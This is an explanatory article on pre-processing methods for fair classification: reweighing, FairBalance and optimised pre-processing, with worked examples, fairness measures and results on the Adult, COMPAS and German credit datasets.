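# Reweighing and Optimised Pre-processing for Fair Classification, and How to Check Their Claimed Gains Across Datasets

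## The problem, the two methods and the measures of fairness

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as job applicants into accept and reject, or defendants into likely and unlikely to reoffend. Developers train it on past cases, each with a set of facts (its features) and a recorded outcome (its label). A learning algorithm searches for the rule that best predicts the label from the features. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how such rules treat different groups of people, and how to narrow the differences. The protected attribute is the characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex, race or age.

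Reweighing and optimised pre-processing are two methods from this field. Both change the training data and leave the learning algorithm as it is.

### How past differences reach new decisions

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that wants to use its years of records on job candidates to automate part of its matching. The bureau counts a match as a success if the company hired the candidate, but for senior posts the companies favoured white men. A program trained to agree with these records will apply the same preference to new candidates, because a rule that prefers white men agrees with the records more often than one that ignores race and sex.

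A classifier can also discriminate when its labels are correct. In another of Kamiran and Calders' examples, borrowers who lose their jobs are less likely to default if their families help with repayments, but the bank cannot observe which families would help. If family support is more common in one ethnic group, ethnicity becomes a proxy for it, and a classifier that uses ethnicity predicts defaults better. Accuracy against the recorded labels is a sensible measure of a repair for the bank, but a doubtful one for the bureau, whose labels are biased. Kamiran and Calders concede this but use accuracy anyway, since any alternative would require guessing which labels are wrong.

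They illustrate the problem with a small table of job applicants:

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | Accepted |
| M | Native | University | Board | Accepted |
| M | Native | High school | Board | Accepted |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Accepted |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Rejected |
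| F | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| F | Native | High school | Education | Rejected |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | Accepted |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| F | Native | High school | Board | Accepted |

The companies accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a favourable label, here 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. The label gap is the difference between the base rates, here 0.4. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a favourable decision from a classifier, and the prediction gap is the difference between the selection rates. A fairness method that works on the data acts directly on the label gap, but the people being classified experience the prediction gap.

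### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

Removing the sex column before training does not close the gap in the table above. Every applicant for an education job was a woman, and the companies rejected all three. A rule that accepts all applicants for board and healthcare jobs and rejects all applicants for education jobs doesn't use sex, and it matches nine of the ten labels. But it accepts all five men and only two of the five women, so its prediction gap is 0.6, wider than the gap in the data.

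The effect is smaller on real data but just as persistent. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, which classifies each case through a series of simple tests, with and without the protected attribute. On census income data, where the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the protected attribute is sex, the prediction gap was 16.48% with the attribute and 16.65% without it. The label gap in that dataset is 19.45%, so the tree reproduced most of it either way. This is probably because other columns are related to sex. One records a person's relationship within the household, with values such as husband and wife, and others record marital status and weekly working hours.

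On German credit data, deleting the sensitive attribute reduced the gap from 11.09% to 9.32%. That dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so nine changed decisions in the smaller group would be enough to produce the fall. In a dataset of US communities, split by the share of Black residents, the gap fell from 40.14% to 38.07%. The exception is the 2001 Dutch census, where deleting sex roughly halved the gap in predicted occupational level, from 34.91% to 17.92%, though the remaining gap is still large. Deletion can therefore help, but not reliably, and how much it helps depends on how well the remaining columns predict the deleted attribute. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect.

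One can also delete the columns that correlate most with sex. When this was tried as a baseline on the census data, each further deletion typically lowered accuracy as well as the gap, because the deleted columns also carry information about income.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel, in *Justicia* (2021), give an example of a decision tree that uses fitness and income, but not age, to decide who is eligible for health insurance. Fitness declines with age, while income rises. About 82% of people under 40 pass the tree's fitness test, compared with 1% of people over 40, and the tree selects 72% of the younger group and 18% of the older one.

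Laws in some places already cover this problem. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which Kamiran and Calders quote, also covers treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic that people of their sex generally have. An employer there could not use the fact that it had dropped the sex column from its data as a defence.

### Where the two methods intervene

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) describes three points at which developers can act to make a classifier fairer. They can change the training data (pre-processing) or change the learning algorithm, for instance by adding a penalty for group differences to the quantity it minimises (in-processing). They can also leave both unchanged and adjust the finished classifier's decisions, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off score (post-processing).

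Reweighing and optimised pre-processing are both applied at the data stage. Reweighing gives each training case a weight that depends only on its group and label, so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. For example, an accepted woman in the table above would get a weight of 1.5. Optimised pre-processing randomly edits features and labels. A constrained optimisation chooses the probabilities of these edits to shrink the label gap while keeping the data as a whole, and each person's record, close to the original.

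Pre-processing works with any classifier and keeps the protected attribute out of the decision itself. Separate cut-offs for men and women require the program to know each applicant's sex. Kamiran and Calders rule that out for their own methods because whoever answers for the decisions may face a charge of reverse discrimination. The weakness of pre-processing is that it doesn't change the decisions directly. Kamiran and Calders argue that a classifier trained on data without a label gap will probably have a smaller prediction gap, but this has to be tested for each classifier, using test data that the method has not altered.

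### Three measures

Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a favourable label, and A for the protected attribute. The selection rate of group a is

SR(a) = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a].

Ghosh and colleagues call this quantity the "positive predictive value", a term that normally means the share of selected people whose true label is favourable. Two of the three measures compare selection rates.

- Disparate impact ratio = lowest SR(a) ÷ highest SR(a). Parity is 1.
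- Statistical parity difference = highest SR(a) − lowest SR(a). Parity is 0.

The remaining measure takes the recorded labels into account. The true positive rate, TPR(a) = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a], is the share of a group's cases with a favourable recorded label that the classifier selects. The false positive rate, FPR(a) = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a], is the share of the group's cases with an unfavourable recorded label that the classifier selects.

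- Equalised odds difference = the larger of the gap between groups in TPR and the gap between groups in FPR. Parity is 0.

The first two measures apply to labels as well as decisions. For the ten applicants, the difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

Measuring equalised odds requires a classifier, and two hypothetical ones show how much the measures can differ. Suppose the first reproduces all ten labels exactly. It selects every deserving applicant and no undeserving one in both groups, so its equalised odds difference is 0, but its statistical parity difference is still 0.4. Suppose the second accepts three men, all deserving, and three women, two of them deserving. Its statistical parity difference is 0 and its ratio is 1. But the true positive rate is 3/4 for men and 1 for women, and the false positive rate is 0 for men and 1/3 for women, so the equalised odds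 difference is 1/3. It also gets two of the ten labels wrong, the fewest possible at parity if the total number of acceptances stays fixed. Kamiran and Calders prove that, under this condition, closing the gap in acceptance rates lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × gap, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Papers define these measures differently, so their published figures may not be directly comparable. Oldfield and colleagues subtract in a fixed direction, so a disadvantage appears as a negative difference. Their "equal odds" is the average of the two gaps rather than the larger one, which would change the 1/3 above to 0.29.

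The ratio and the difference can disagree, especially when selection rates are close to zero. A lender that approves 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5, which looks like a large disparity, and a difference of 0.01, which looks like parity. A lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a ratio of 0.83 and a difference of 0.10. The first lender is fairer by the difference, and the second is fairer by the ratio. The ratio is also unstable at low rates. With 200 men and 200 women, the first lender approves four men and two women, and approving two more women would raise the ratio to 1.

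The difference in approval rates can therefore shrink without a real gain in fairness. If an intervention cuts approvals from 20% and 10% to 2% and 1%, the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.01 only because almost nobody gets a loan any more, and the ratio does not change. The ratio, however, depends on which outcome is treated as favourable. The lender that approves 2% and 1% rejects 98% and 99%, so the ratio of its rejection rates is 0.99. The size of the difference is 0.01 for both approvals and rejections.

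### The four-fifths threshold

Papers on fair classification often treat a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 as the pass mark. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

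This is a rule of thumb for opening an inquiry, and the machine learning literature tends to drop its qualifications. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. For example, the ten applicants' ratio of 0.5 is far below the threshold, but if six acceptances were assigned to ten people at random, men would get at least four of them 26% of the time. The Guidelines also cover only employment and exclude age discrimination, so their 0.8 threshold was not written for lending, court decisions or comparisons of age groups.

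Its legal backing in the US is also weakening. Since Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional but noted that they were still in effect, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

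### The three datasets

Most evidence on the two methods comes from three public datasets. Adult is the census income data used in the decision-tree experiment above. COMPAS is named after a risk score that US courts use, and contains criminal histories published by the news organisation ProPublica. German credit describes applicants at a German bank. The counts and label gaps below come from Oldfield and colleagues.

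| | Adult | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 5,278 | 1,000 |
| What the classifier predicts | Income above $50,000 a year | Reoffending within two years | Good or bad credit risk |
| Favourable outcome | Income above $50,000 | No reoffending | Good risk |
| People with that label | 11,687 (23.9%) | 2,795 (53.0%) | 700 (70.0%) |
| Usual protected attributes | Sex, race | Race, sometimes sex | Sex, age |
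| Ratio of base rates | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Difference in base rates | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |

The Adult figures compare 32,650 men with 16,192 women, and about 30% of the men and 11% of the women have the favourable label. The German credit figures also fit a split by sex. The COMPAS figures very probably do too, although most studies of that dataset use race. Their ratio of 0.788 and difference of 0.135 imply base rates of about 0.50 and 0.64, which average out to 0.53 only if the worse-off group makes up nearly four-fifths of the file. Men make up that share, whereas Black defendants make up about three-fifths. Readers should therefore not compare these two figures with results by race.

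Errors in the files aside, the three datasets differ in how well they test a method. Adult has a large gap in base rates, which leaves a method much to correct, and its more than 48,000 rows make a gain easier to detect. COMPAS is just below the four-fifths line, so a small shift turns a fail into a pass. German credit is above the line before any correction.

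## How to reweigh a training set, and what the weights guarantee

Reweighing removes the label gap from a training set without editing any record. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy introduced it in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). Kamiran and Calders later described the version that IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, AIF360, follows.

### The formula and the steps

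Write P(s) for the share of training cases in group s, P(c) for the share with label c, and P(s,c) for the share with both. Every case in group s with label c gets the weight

W(s,c) = P(s) × P(c) ÷ P(s,c).

P(s) × P(c) is the share of cases that would have this combination if group and label were independent, and P(s,c) is the share that actually has it. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence therefore get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

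Dividing the top and bottom of the weight formula by P(s) shows that the weight of a favourable case is the overall base rate divided by its group's base rate. On Adult, the overall base rate is 23.9% and the rate for women is 10.9%, so a woman with a high income gets a weight of 2.19, while a man with a high income gets 0.79. For low incomes, the weights are 0.85 for women and 1.09 for men.

The procedure has no settings to tune:

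1. Set the test data aside. Only training cases get weights.
2. Count the training cases in each group, with each label, and in each (group, label) cell.
3. Compute one weight per cell from these counts.
4. Attach to each case the weight of its cell.
5. Train the classifier on the weighted cases.
6. Measure accuracy and fairness on the test data, without weights.

For the ten job applicants, half are women and six have the label "accepted", which gives these weights:

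| Cell | Cases | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, accepted men have a total weight of 3 out of 5, and so do accepted women, so both base rates are 0.6 and the label gap is zero. This works for any dataset with no empty cells, because each cell's weighted share is P(s,c) × W(s,c) = P(s) × P(c), which makes group and label independent. The weights also preserve the size of each group and the overall base rate.

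A decision tree adds up the cases' weights where it would otherwise count the cases. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a score between 0 and 1, multiplies each case's training error by that case's weight. Either way, a mistake on the one rejected man now has a weight of 2, while a mistake on an accepted man has a weight of 0.75.

### Sampling, for learners that cannot take weights

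For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set in which the size of each cell equals its weighted count. For the ten applicants, the new set has three accepted men, two rejected men, three accepted women and two rejected women. This means removing one accepted man and one rejected woman, and including the rejected man and one of the accepted women twice.

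Uniform sampling picks these people at random within each cell. Preferential sampling trains a classifier to score everyone, then picks the people closest to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Kamiran and Calders scored the ten applicants with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. With those scores, preferential sampling would remove the accepted man with the lowest score (69%) and the rejected woman with the highest (40%). It would duplicate the rejected man (30%) and the accepted woman with the lower score (76%).

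*Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) describes a looser version that draws cases from the whole training set with probabilities proportional to their weights. A case with weight 2.4 is four times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with weight 0.6. The cell sizes then vary from sample to sample, and the label gap is zero only on average. This hardly matters with a dataset as large as Adult, but it can matter with one as small as German credit. The trained classifier also depends on the sample, so anyone who uses this method should repeat the training with several samples.

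### Why the decisions still differ

A zero label gap in the training data does not guarantee a zero prediction gap. In the ten-applicant example, a learner that uses only job type rejects just the education applicants, with or without weights. Weighting cannot change its decision for board applicants, who are all labelled accepted, or education applicants, who are all labelled rejected. In healthcare, the accepted man and woman have a total weight of 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 and the rejected man has a weight of 2, so the learner still accepts healthcare applicants. The prediction gap therefore stays at 0.6.

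All cases in a cell have the same weight, so weighting leaves the mix of features within the cell unchanged. Accepted women, for example, have the same mix of jobs and degrees in the weighted data as in the original. Weighting therefore doesn't change a given classifier's true positive rate or false positive rate in any group. It does change the classifier's selection rates, because they also depend on the base rates, but the people the classifier is used on have the real base rates.

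Suppose a classifier has true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups, and let b(m) and b(w) be the base rates of men and women. Then

SR(m) = t × b(m) + f × (1 − b(m)) = f + (t − f) × b(m)

SR(w) = f + (t − f) × b(w)

prediction gap = (t − f) × (b(m) − b(w)).

Suppose a classifier has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f for both groups. On the weighted data the groups have equal base rates, so the classifier selects them at equal rates. On unweighted data, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by t − f. In the Adult dataset, the base rates for men and women differ by 19.45 points. A classifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 would select 31.26% of men and 17.65% of women, a gap of 13.6 points and a disparate impact ratio of 0.56. Reducing the gap to 5 points would require t − f to fall to 0.26, which would make the classifier much worse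 at telling high earners from low earners.

In practice the rates usually differ between groups. With p for the overall base rate, the general formula is

prediction gap = gap on the weighted data + (t(m) − f(m)) × (b(m) − p) + (t(w) − f(w)) × (p − b(w)).

For the job-type rule, the gap on the weighted data is 0.4, the men's term is 0 and the women's term is 0.2, so the gap in use is 0.6. If men have the higher base rate and the classifier is better than chance in both groups, both added terms are positive. A classifier that selects men and women at the same rate on the weighted data will therefore still select men at a higher rate in use. To reach parity in use, a classifier would have to select women at a higher rate on the weighted data.

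Reweighing can still narrow the gap because it changes which rule the learner finds. Suppose a column is related to income only through its correlation with sex. In the weighted data sex no longer predicts income, so this column doesn't either, and using it doesn't help the learner. A column that also predicts income among women or among men remains useful, and using it can preserve part of the gap in the decisions. Job type is such a column, since it perfectly separates the accepted women from the rejected ones. How much of the gap disappears therefore depends on the dataset, and Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that pre-processing gives no guarantee about the final classifier.

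### Kamiran and Calders' experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on Adult, the 2001 Dutch census and the data on US communities. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They pre-processed only the nine training parts each time, and computed accuracy and the prediction gap from the pooled predictions for all ten test parts.

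They trained five learners with default settings on each version of the data: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by a vote among the 1, 3 or 7 most similar training cases.

The main alternative to reweighing was relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging. It changes some women's labels from rejected to accepted and the same number of men's labels from accepted to rejected. The number of labels to change in each group is the label gap × number of women × number of men ÷ total, which for the ten applicants is 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. As in preferential sampling, a classifier first scores the cases, and relabelling starts with those nearest the boundary.

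All the pre-processing methods lowered the prediction gap on Adult, and reweighing kept accuracy high. But relabelling gave a better trade-off between gap and accuracy than reweighing or uniform sampling, and the best results came from relabelling and preferential sampling. Kamiran and Calders show reweighing's scores only in charts, but they report that preferential sampling with a decision tree lowered the gap from 16.48% to 3.32% and accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

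A likely reason for the ranking is that both leading methods concentrate on borderline cases, which changes the mix of features within the cells. Reweighing leaves that mix unchanged. Relabelling also removes some of the historical labels that the classifier would otherwise learn to reproduce.

For German credit, Kamiran and Calders refer readers to their earlier paper, *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), which uses relabelling. They report that relabelling significantly reduced the gap in all experiments on a credit approval dataset without losing too much accuracy. This result is weak evidence about reweighing, since relabelling did better than reweighing on the other datasets.

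In 2009, Kamiran and Calders found that the gap between age groups in the German credit data was widest at a threshold of 25, and *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) adopted that threshold for this reason. This choice favours any method tested afterwards, because the widest of many gaps is probably due partly to chance and may shrink on new data even without a correction.

### Why reweighing can miss equalised odds

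Kamiran and Calders measured only selection rates. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, analysed how weights can affect equalised odds. To make the mathematics tractable, they replaced each yes-or-no decision with its underlying score between 0 and 1.

Let T be the average score of a group's favourable cases and F the average score of its unfavourable cases. These are smoothed versions of the true and false positive rates. Let r be the weighted number of favourable cases in the group divided by the weighted number of unfavourable ones. When logistic regression has reached its optimum, its weighted errors add up to zero over the training data. If they also add up to zero within each group, then

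F = r × (1 − T) in each group.

Equalised odds require T and F to be the same in both groups, so r must also be the same unless the classifier is perfect. Without weights, r on Adult is 0.44 for men and 0.12 for women, so if T were 0.6 in both groups, F would be 0.17 for men and 0.05 for women. Yu and colleagues conclude that equal values of r are a necessary condition for equalised odds. Reweighing meets this condition because it gives both groups the overall ratio, which is 0.31 on Adult.

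But many different pairs of T and F satisfy the equation. With r = 0.31, men could have T = 0.6 and F = 0.13 while women have T = 0.4 and F = 0.19, a difference of 0.2 in true positive rates. Reweighing makes equalised odds possible, but the weights don't force the learner to achieve them.

Yu and colleagues therefore propose different weights, called FairBalance. Each case's weight is the size of its group divided by the size of its cell. For the ten applicants, the weights are 1.25 for accepted men, 5 for the rejected man, 2.5 for accepted women and 1.67 for rejected women. Every cell then has a weighted count of 5, so r = 1 and T + F = 1 in both groups. The average odds difference is half the difference between the groups' values of T + F, so it is guaranteed to be zero, but only for scores on the training data.

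With reweighing, the average odds difference equals the difference in T multiplied by (1 − r) ÷ 2. This factor is 0.34 on Adult. Its absolute value is about 0.06 on COMPAS, where the two labels are almost equally common, and about 0.67 on German credit.

A zero average odds difference is a weaker condition than equalised odds. If the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 for men and 0.6 and 0.4 for women, the average odds difference is zero because both pairs sum to 1, but each rate still differs by 0.2 between the groups.

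Yu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with logistic regression. They repeated each experiment 30 times, training on a random 70% of the data and testing on the rest. Where a dataset had two protected attributes, they formed four groups, such as white women and non-white men. The table gives median results on four of the datasets, computed from decisions rather than scores. The true positive rate gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

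| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| | Reweighing | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | FairBalance | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| | Reweighing | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | FairBalance | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| German credit | None | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| | Reweighing | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
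| | FairBalance | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Credit card default | None | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| | Reweighing | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | FairBalance | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The Adult results fit the analysis. Reweighing nearly halved the average odds gap but barely changed the true positive rate gap. FairBalance had smaller gaps on both measures but lost four points of accuracy. On German credit, reweighing had a smaller true positive rate gap than FairBalance, though each test set contained only 300 people.

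On the credit card data (30,000 clients), FairBalance made both gaps larger and lowered accuracy by 12 points, but the average odds gap measured on scores fell from 0.08 to 0.01. Giving both labels equal weight pulls the average weighted score to 0.5, the cut-off for a favourable decision. Many people then probably score close to the cut-off, where a small difference can change the decision. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance mainly for its results on scores, so anyone whose system makes yes-or-no decisions should check the decisions as well.

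Their analysis also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. For the employment bureau, whose records favour white men, a classifier could satisfy equalised odds by copying the biased labels exactly. When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds has a gap in selection rates of (t − f) times the label gap, so it reaches parity only if t = f. A developer therefore has to choose the target measure before choosing the weights.

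### Whether the model may see the protected attribute

Computing the weights requires the protected attribute in the training data, but the finished classifier doesn't have to use it. Kamiran and Calders ran their Adult experiments with and without the attribute as a classifier input and got very similar results.

For logistic regression, the weights' guarantees depend on whether sex is an input. If it is, the model can raise or lower all women's scores by a constant amount, so training makes the weighted errors add up to zero for men and women separately, as the FairBalance analysis requires. The weighted average score is then equal in both groups. If sex is not an input, the weighted errors only have to cancel over the whole training set, so women's scores can be too low as long as men's are too high.

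The drawback is that two applicants who differ only in sex can then get different scores, which Kamiran and Calders want to avoid because of the legal risk. A developer who shares that concern should leave the attribute out and measure the remaining gap, because the weights no longer guarantee its size.

### Several attributes and small cells

Weights computed for sex alone can leave gaps by race or age, and Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing a gender gap may even introduce an age gap. Suppose the favourable label goes to 80% of 200 men, 60% of 100 white women and 20% of 100 Black women. The base rates are 80% for men and 40% for women, as among the ten applicants, so the weights are the same. In the weighted data, men and women both have a base rate of 60%, but the rate is 77% for white women and 36% for Black women. The gap between these two groups has grown from 40 to 41 points.

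The remedy is to treat each combination of attribute values as its own group and apply the same formula. Two attributes with two values each give four groups and eight weights. AIF360 does not do this automatically. An older release computes four weights, for one privileged and one unprivileged group, and leaves the weight of any case in neither group unchanged.

More groups also mean smaller cells. If a group of 20 people has two favourable cases and the overall base rate is 0.6, each of those two cases gets a weight of 6. With one more favourable case in the group, the weight would be about 4, so a single record can change how much the learner relies on a handful of people.

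Cells become small quickly in the German credit dataset, which has 810 people over 25 and 190 aged 25 or under, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). A 70% training sample contains about 133 of the younger group. Splitting them by sex and label gives four cells, the smallest of which can have at most about 33 people.

Uneven weights can make estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the ten applicants it is 8.3. For Adult, weighted by sex, it is about 93% of the number of rows, so the weights reduce precision only slightly.

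Reweighing cannot fix an empty cell, because no weight can create cases that do not exist. If no woman in the training data has the favourable label, women's base rate stays at zero whatever the weights. The AIF360 release divides by the size of each cell without checking for zero. The resulting infinite weight applies to no one, so the program can finish and return data that still have a label gap. Developers should print the cell counts before training and recompute the label gap afterwards.

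### Models that fit the data whatever the weights

Training minimises the sum of each case's error multiplied by its weight. If a model can bring every error to zero, the sum is zero for any positive weights, so the weights matter only when the model can't avoid some errors.

The ten applicants show this too. If the job-type rule also rejects healthcare applicants with a university degree, it matches all ten labels. It then has no errors with or without the weights, and its prediction gap is 0.4, the same as the original label gap. The weights also have no effect on a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training case whatever that case's weight.

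Kamiran and Calders found that pre-processing works better with unstable classifiers, which react strongly to small changes in the data. This seems to contradict the argument, but their controlled test used relabelled data. They varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19, and the prediction gap was smallest with few neighbours. A classifier that copies its neighbour's label will also copy a corrected label. Reweighing doesn't change labels, so this result may not carry over to it.

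The argument is exact only for models that fit the training data perfectly. Large neural networks can come close, but we can't tell from Kamiran and Calders' five learners or Yu and colleagues' logistic regression how much effect the weights would still have in such a network. If the developer stops training early or adds a penalty for complexity, the network will still make some errors on the training data, and the weights will influence which ones.

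A developer can check whether the weights have any effect by training the same model with and without them and comparing the decisions on the test data. If the two models make nearly the same decisions and both have close to 100% training accuracy in every cell, the weights probably have no effect. Duplicating cases will not help either, for the same reason, but removing cases or changing their labels can.

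## How to set up and solve optimised pre-processing

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) introduced optimised pre-processing in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. The method rewrites people's records, which reweighing does not do, so it needs a limit on how much any one record may change. Calmon and colleagues saw no explicit limit of this kind in earlier methods.

### The mapping

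The optimisation produces a table of probabilities. Each row represents a combination of group a, features x and label y, and each column represents a possible new combination of features x′ and label y′. The entry p(x′, y′ | x, y, a) is the probability that a person with a, x and y is given x′ and y′. To edit the training data, a program finds each person's row and draws new features and a new label at random using that row's probabilities. The protected attribute doesn't change.

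A table that edits only labels could close the gap among the ten job applicants by changing each accepted man's label to rejected with probability 1/4 and each rejected woman's label to accepted with probability 1/3. On average, this would change one man's label and one woman's, as in relabelling, and the expected base rate would be 0.6 for both groups. The full method can also edit features.

### The optimisation problem

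Write X′ and Y′ for the edited features and label. The problem is to

minimise Δ( p(X′, Y′), p(X, Y) )

subject to these limits, for all groups a and b, all features x and both labels y:

- | Pr[Y′ = y | A = a] ÷ Pr[Y′ = y | A = b] − 1 | ≤ ε
- E[ δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | X = x, Y = y, A = a ] ≤ c
- the probabilities in each row are at least 0 and sum to 1.

Δ measures how far the overall distribution of features and labels has moved. One choice is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the share of each (features, label) combination.

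The limit ε controls how much the new label may depend on the group. The lowest base rate in the edited data must be at least 1 ÷ (1 + ε) of the highest. The disparate impact ratio of the labels is therefore at least about 0.91 when ε = 0.1, and at least 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, when ε = 0.25. If there are two protected attributes, the limit applies to every combination, such as Black women and white men, which avoids the gaps that weights computed for sex alone can leave. Calmon and colleagues warn that a limit on ratios may be too strict when rates are low.

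Another version of the limit compares each group with a fixed target, such as the overall base rate. It needs fewer constraints when there are many groups, but it is looser for the same ε. With ε = 0.15, one group can be 15% below the target and another 15% above. The ratio between them is then 0.85 ÷ 1.15 = 0.74, which fails the four-fifths test even though both groups are within the limit.

The limit c controls distortion, the penalty for changing a person's record. The developer assigns a penalty δ to every possible edit, and the expected penalty must stay within c for every kind of person. If the limit applied only to the average over everybody, the solver could make drastic edits to the records of people with rare combinations of features. A developer can rule out an edit by giving it an infinite penalty. But because c limits the expected penalty, it still permits other large edits if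 their probability is small. In NIPS's reviews of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), one of the machine learning conference's reviewers objected that this could be unfair to a strong loan applicant whose features happened to shift drastically.

Δ does not depend on the protected attribute. Suppose a man and a woman have the same features, and only the man has the favourable label. Swapping their labels narrows the gap and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The solver can therefore close a gap without increasing Δ wherever the distortion limit permits enough swaps.

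### Why a solver can find the best mapping

The unknowns are the entries of the table, and all the limits are linear in them. A group's new base rate, for example, is a weighted sum of entries, with the weights taken from the original data. The limit on group dependence then becomes

Pr[Y′ = y | A = a] ≤ (1 + ε) × Pr[Y′ = y | A = b],

which is a linear inequality. The expected distortion is also a weighted sum of entries, whatever costs the developer chooses.

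If two tables satisfy linear limits, any weighted average of them does too. The usual choices of Δ are convex, which means that the Δ of a weighted average of two tables is never larger than the same weighted average of their Δ values. In a problem with these properties, a table that no small change within the limits can improve is the best one possible. A standard solver can therefore find it, provided that some table satisfies all the limits.

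Without the distortion limit, one optimal solution is to replace each person's record with a random draw from the whole population. This leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so Δ = 0, and makes the new labels independent of the group, so ε can be 0. But each record then describes someone else, so a classifier that receives new cases edited this way would decide each application on another person's data.

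### The COMPAS example

The preprint of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), works through about 5,000 COMPAS records. The protected attributes are sex and race. The features are age (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), prior crimes (none, 1 to 3, more than 3) and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. The label records whether the person reoffended, so here the favourable label is "no". The penalties are:

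| Edit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Move to the next category of age or prior crimes | 1 |
| Change the degree of the charge | 2 |
| Change the label from "reoffended" to "did not" | 2 |
| Change the label from "did not" to "reoffended" | 10,000 |
| Move by more than one category of age or prior crimes | 10,000 |

The feature penalties are squared and added up. Calmon and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5. An edit that costs 10,000 can then have a probability of at most 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or one in 20,000, so it practically never happens. For Δ they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, and its minimum was 0.021. The reoffending rates in the labels changed as follows:

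| Group | Before | After | After, relative to white women |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 | 1.07 |
| White women | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.00 |
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 | 1.10 |
| White men | 0.430 | 0.404 | 1.10 |

The program can hardly ever change a label to reoffence, so in practice it can only lower reoffence rates. The lowest rate, 0.367 for white women, sets a ceiling of 1.1 × 0.367 = 0.404 for the other groups. African-American women were already below this ceiling, and both groups of men end up at it. The published rates give a ratio of 0.404 ÷ 0.367 = 1.101, which meets the limit of 1.1 after allowing for rounding. For the favourable label, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest rises from 0.64 to 0.94.

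The program most often leaves the records of young African-American men who had reoffended unchanged. When it does edit them, it most often changes the label to "did not reoffend", and next most often changes the age group to 25 to 45. The second edit raises the reoffending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes, because it moves some younger reoffenders into their category.

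### When no solution exists

The two limits pull against each other. With a tighter distortion limit of c = 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no solution for ε below about 0.2. Above 0.59 the original data already satisfied the limit and needed no edits. (The rates in the table imply a slightly higher figure, 0.593 ÷ 0.367 − 1 = 0.62.)

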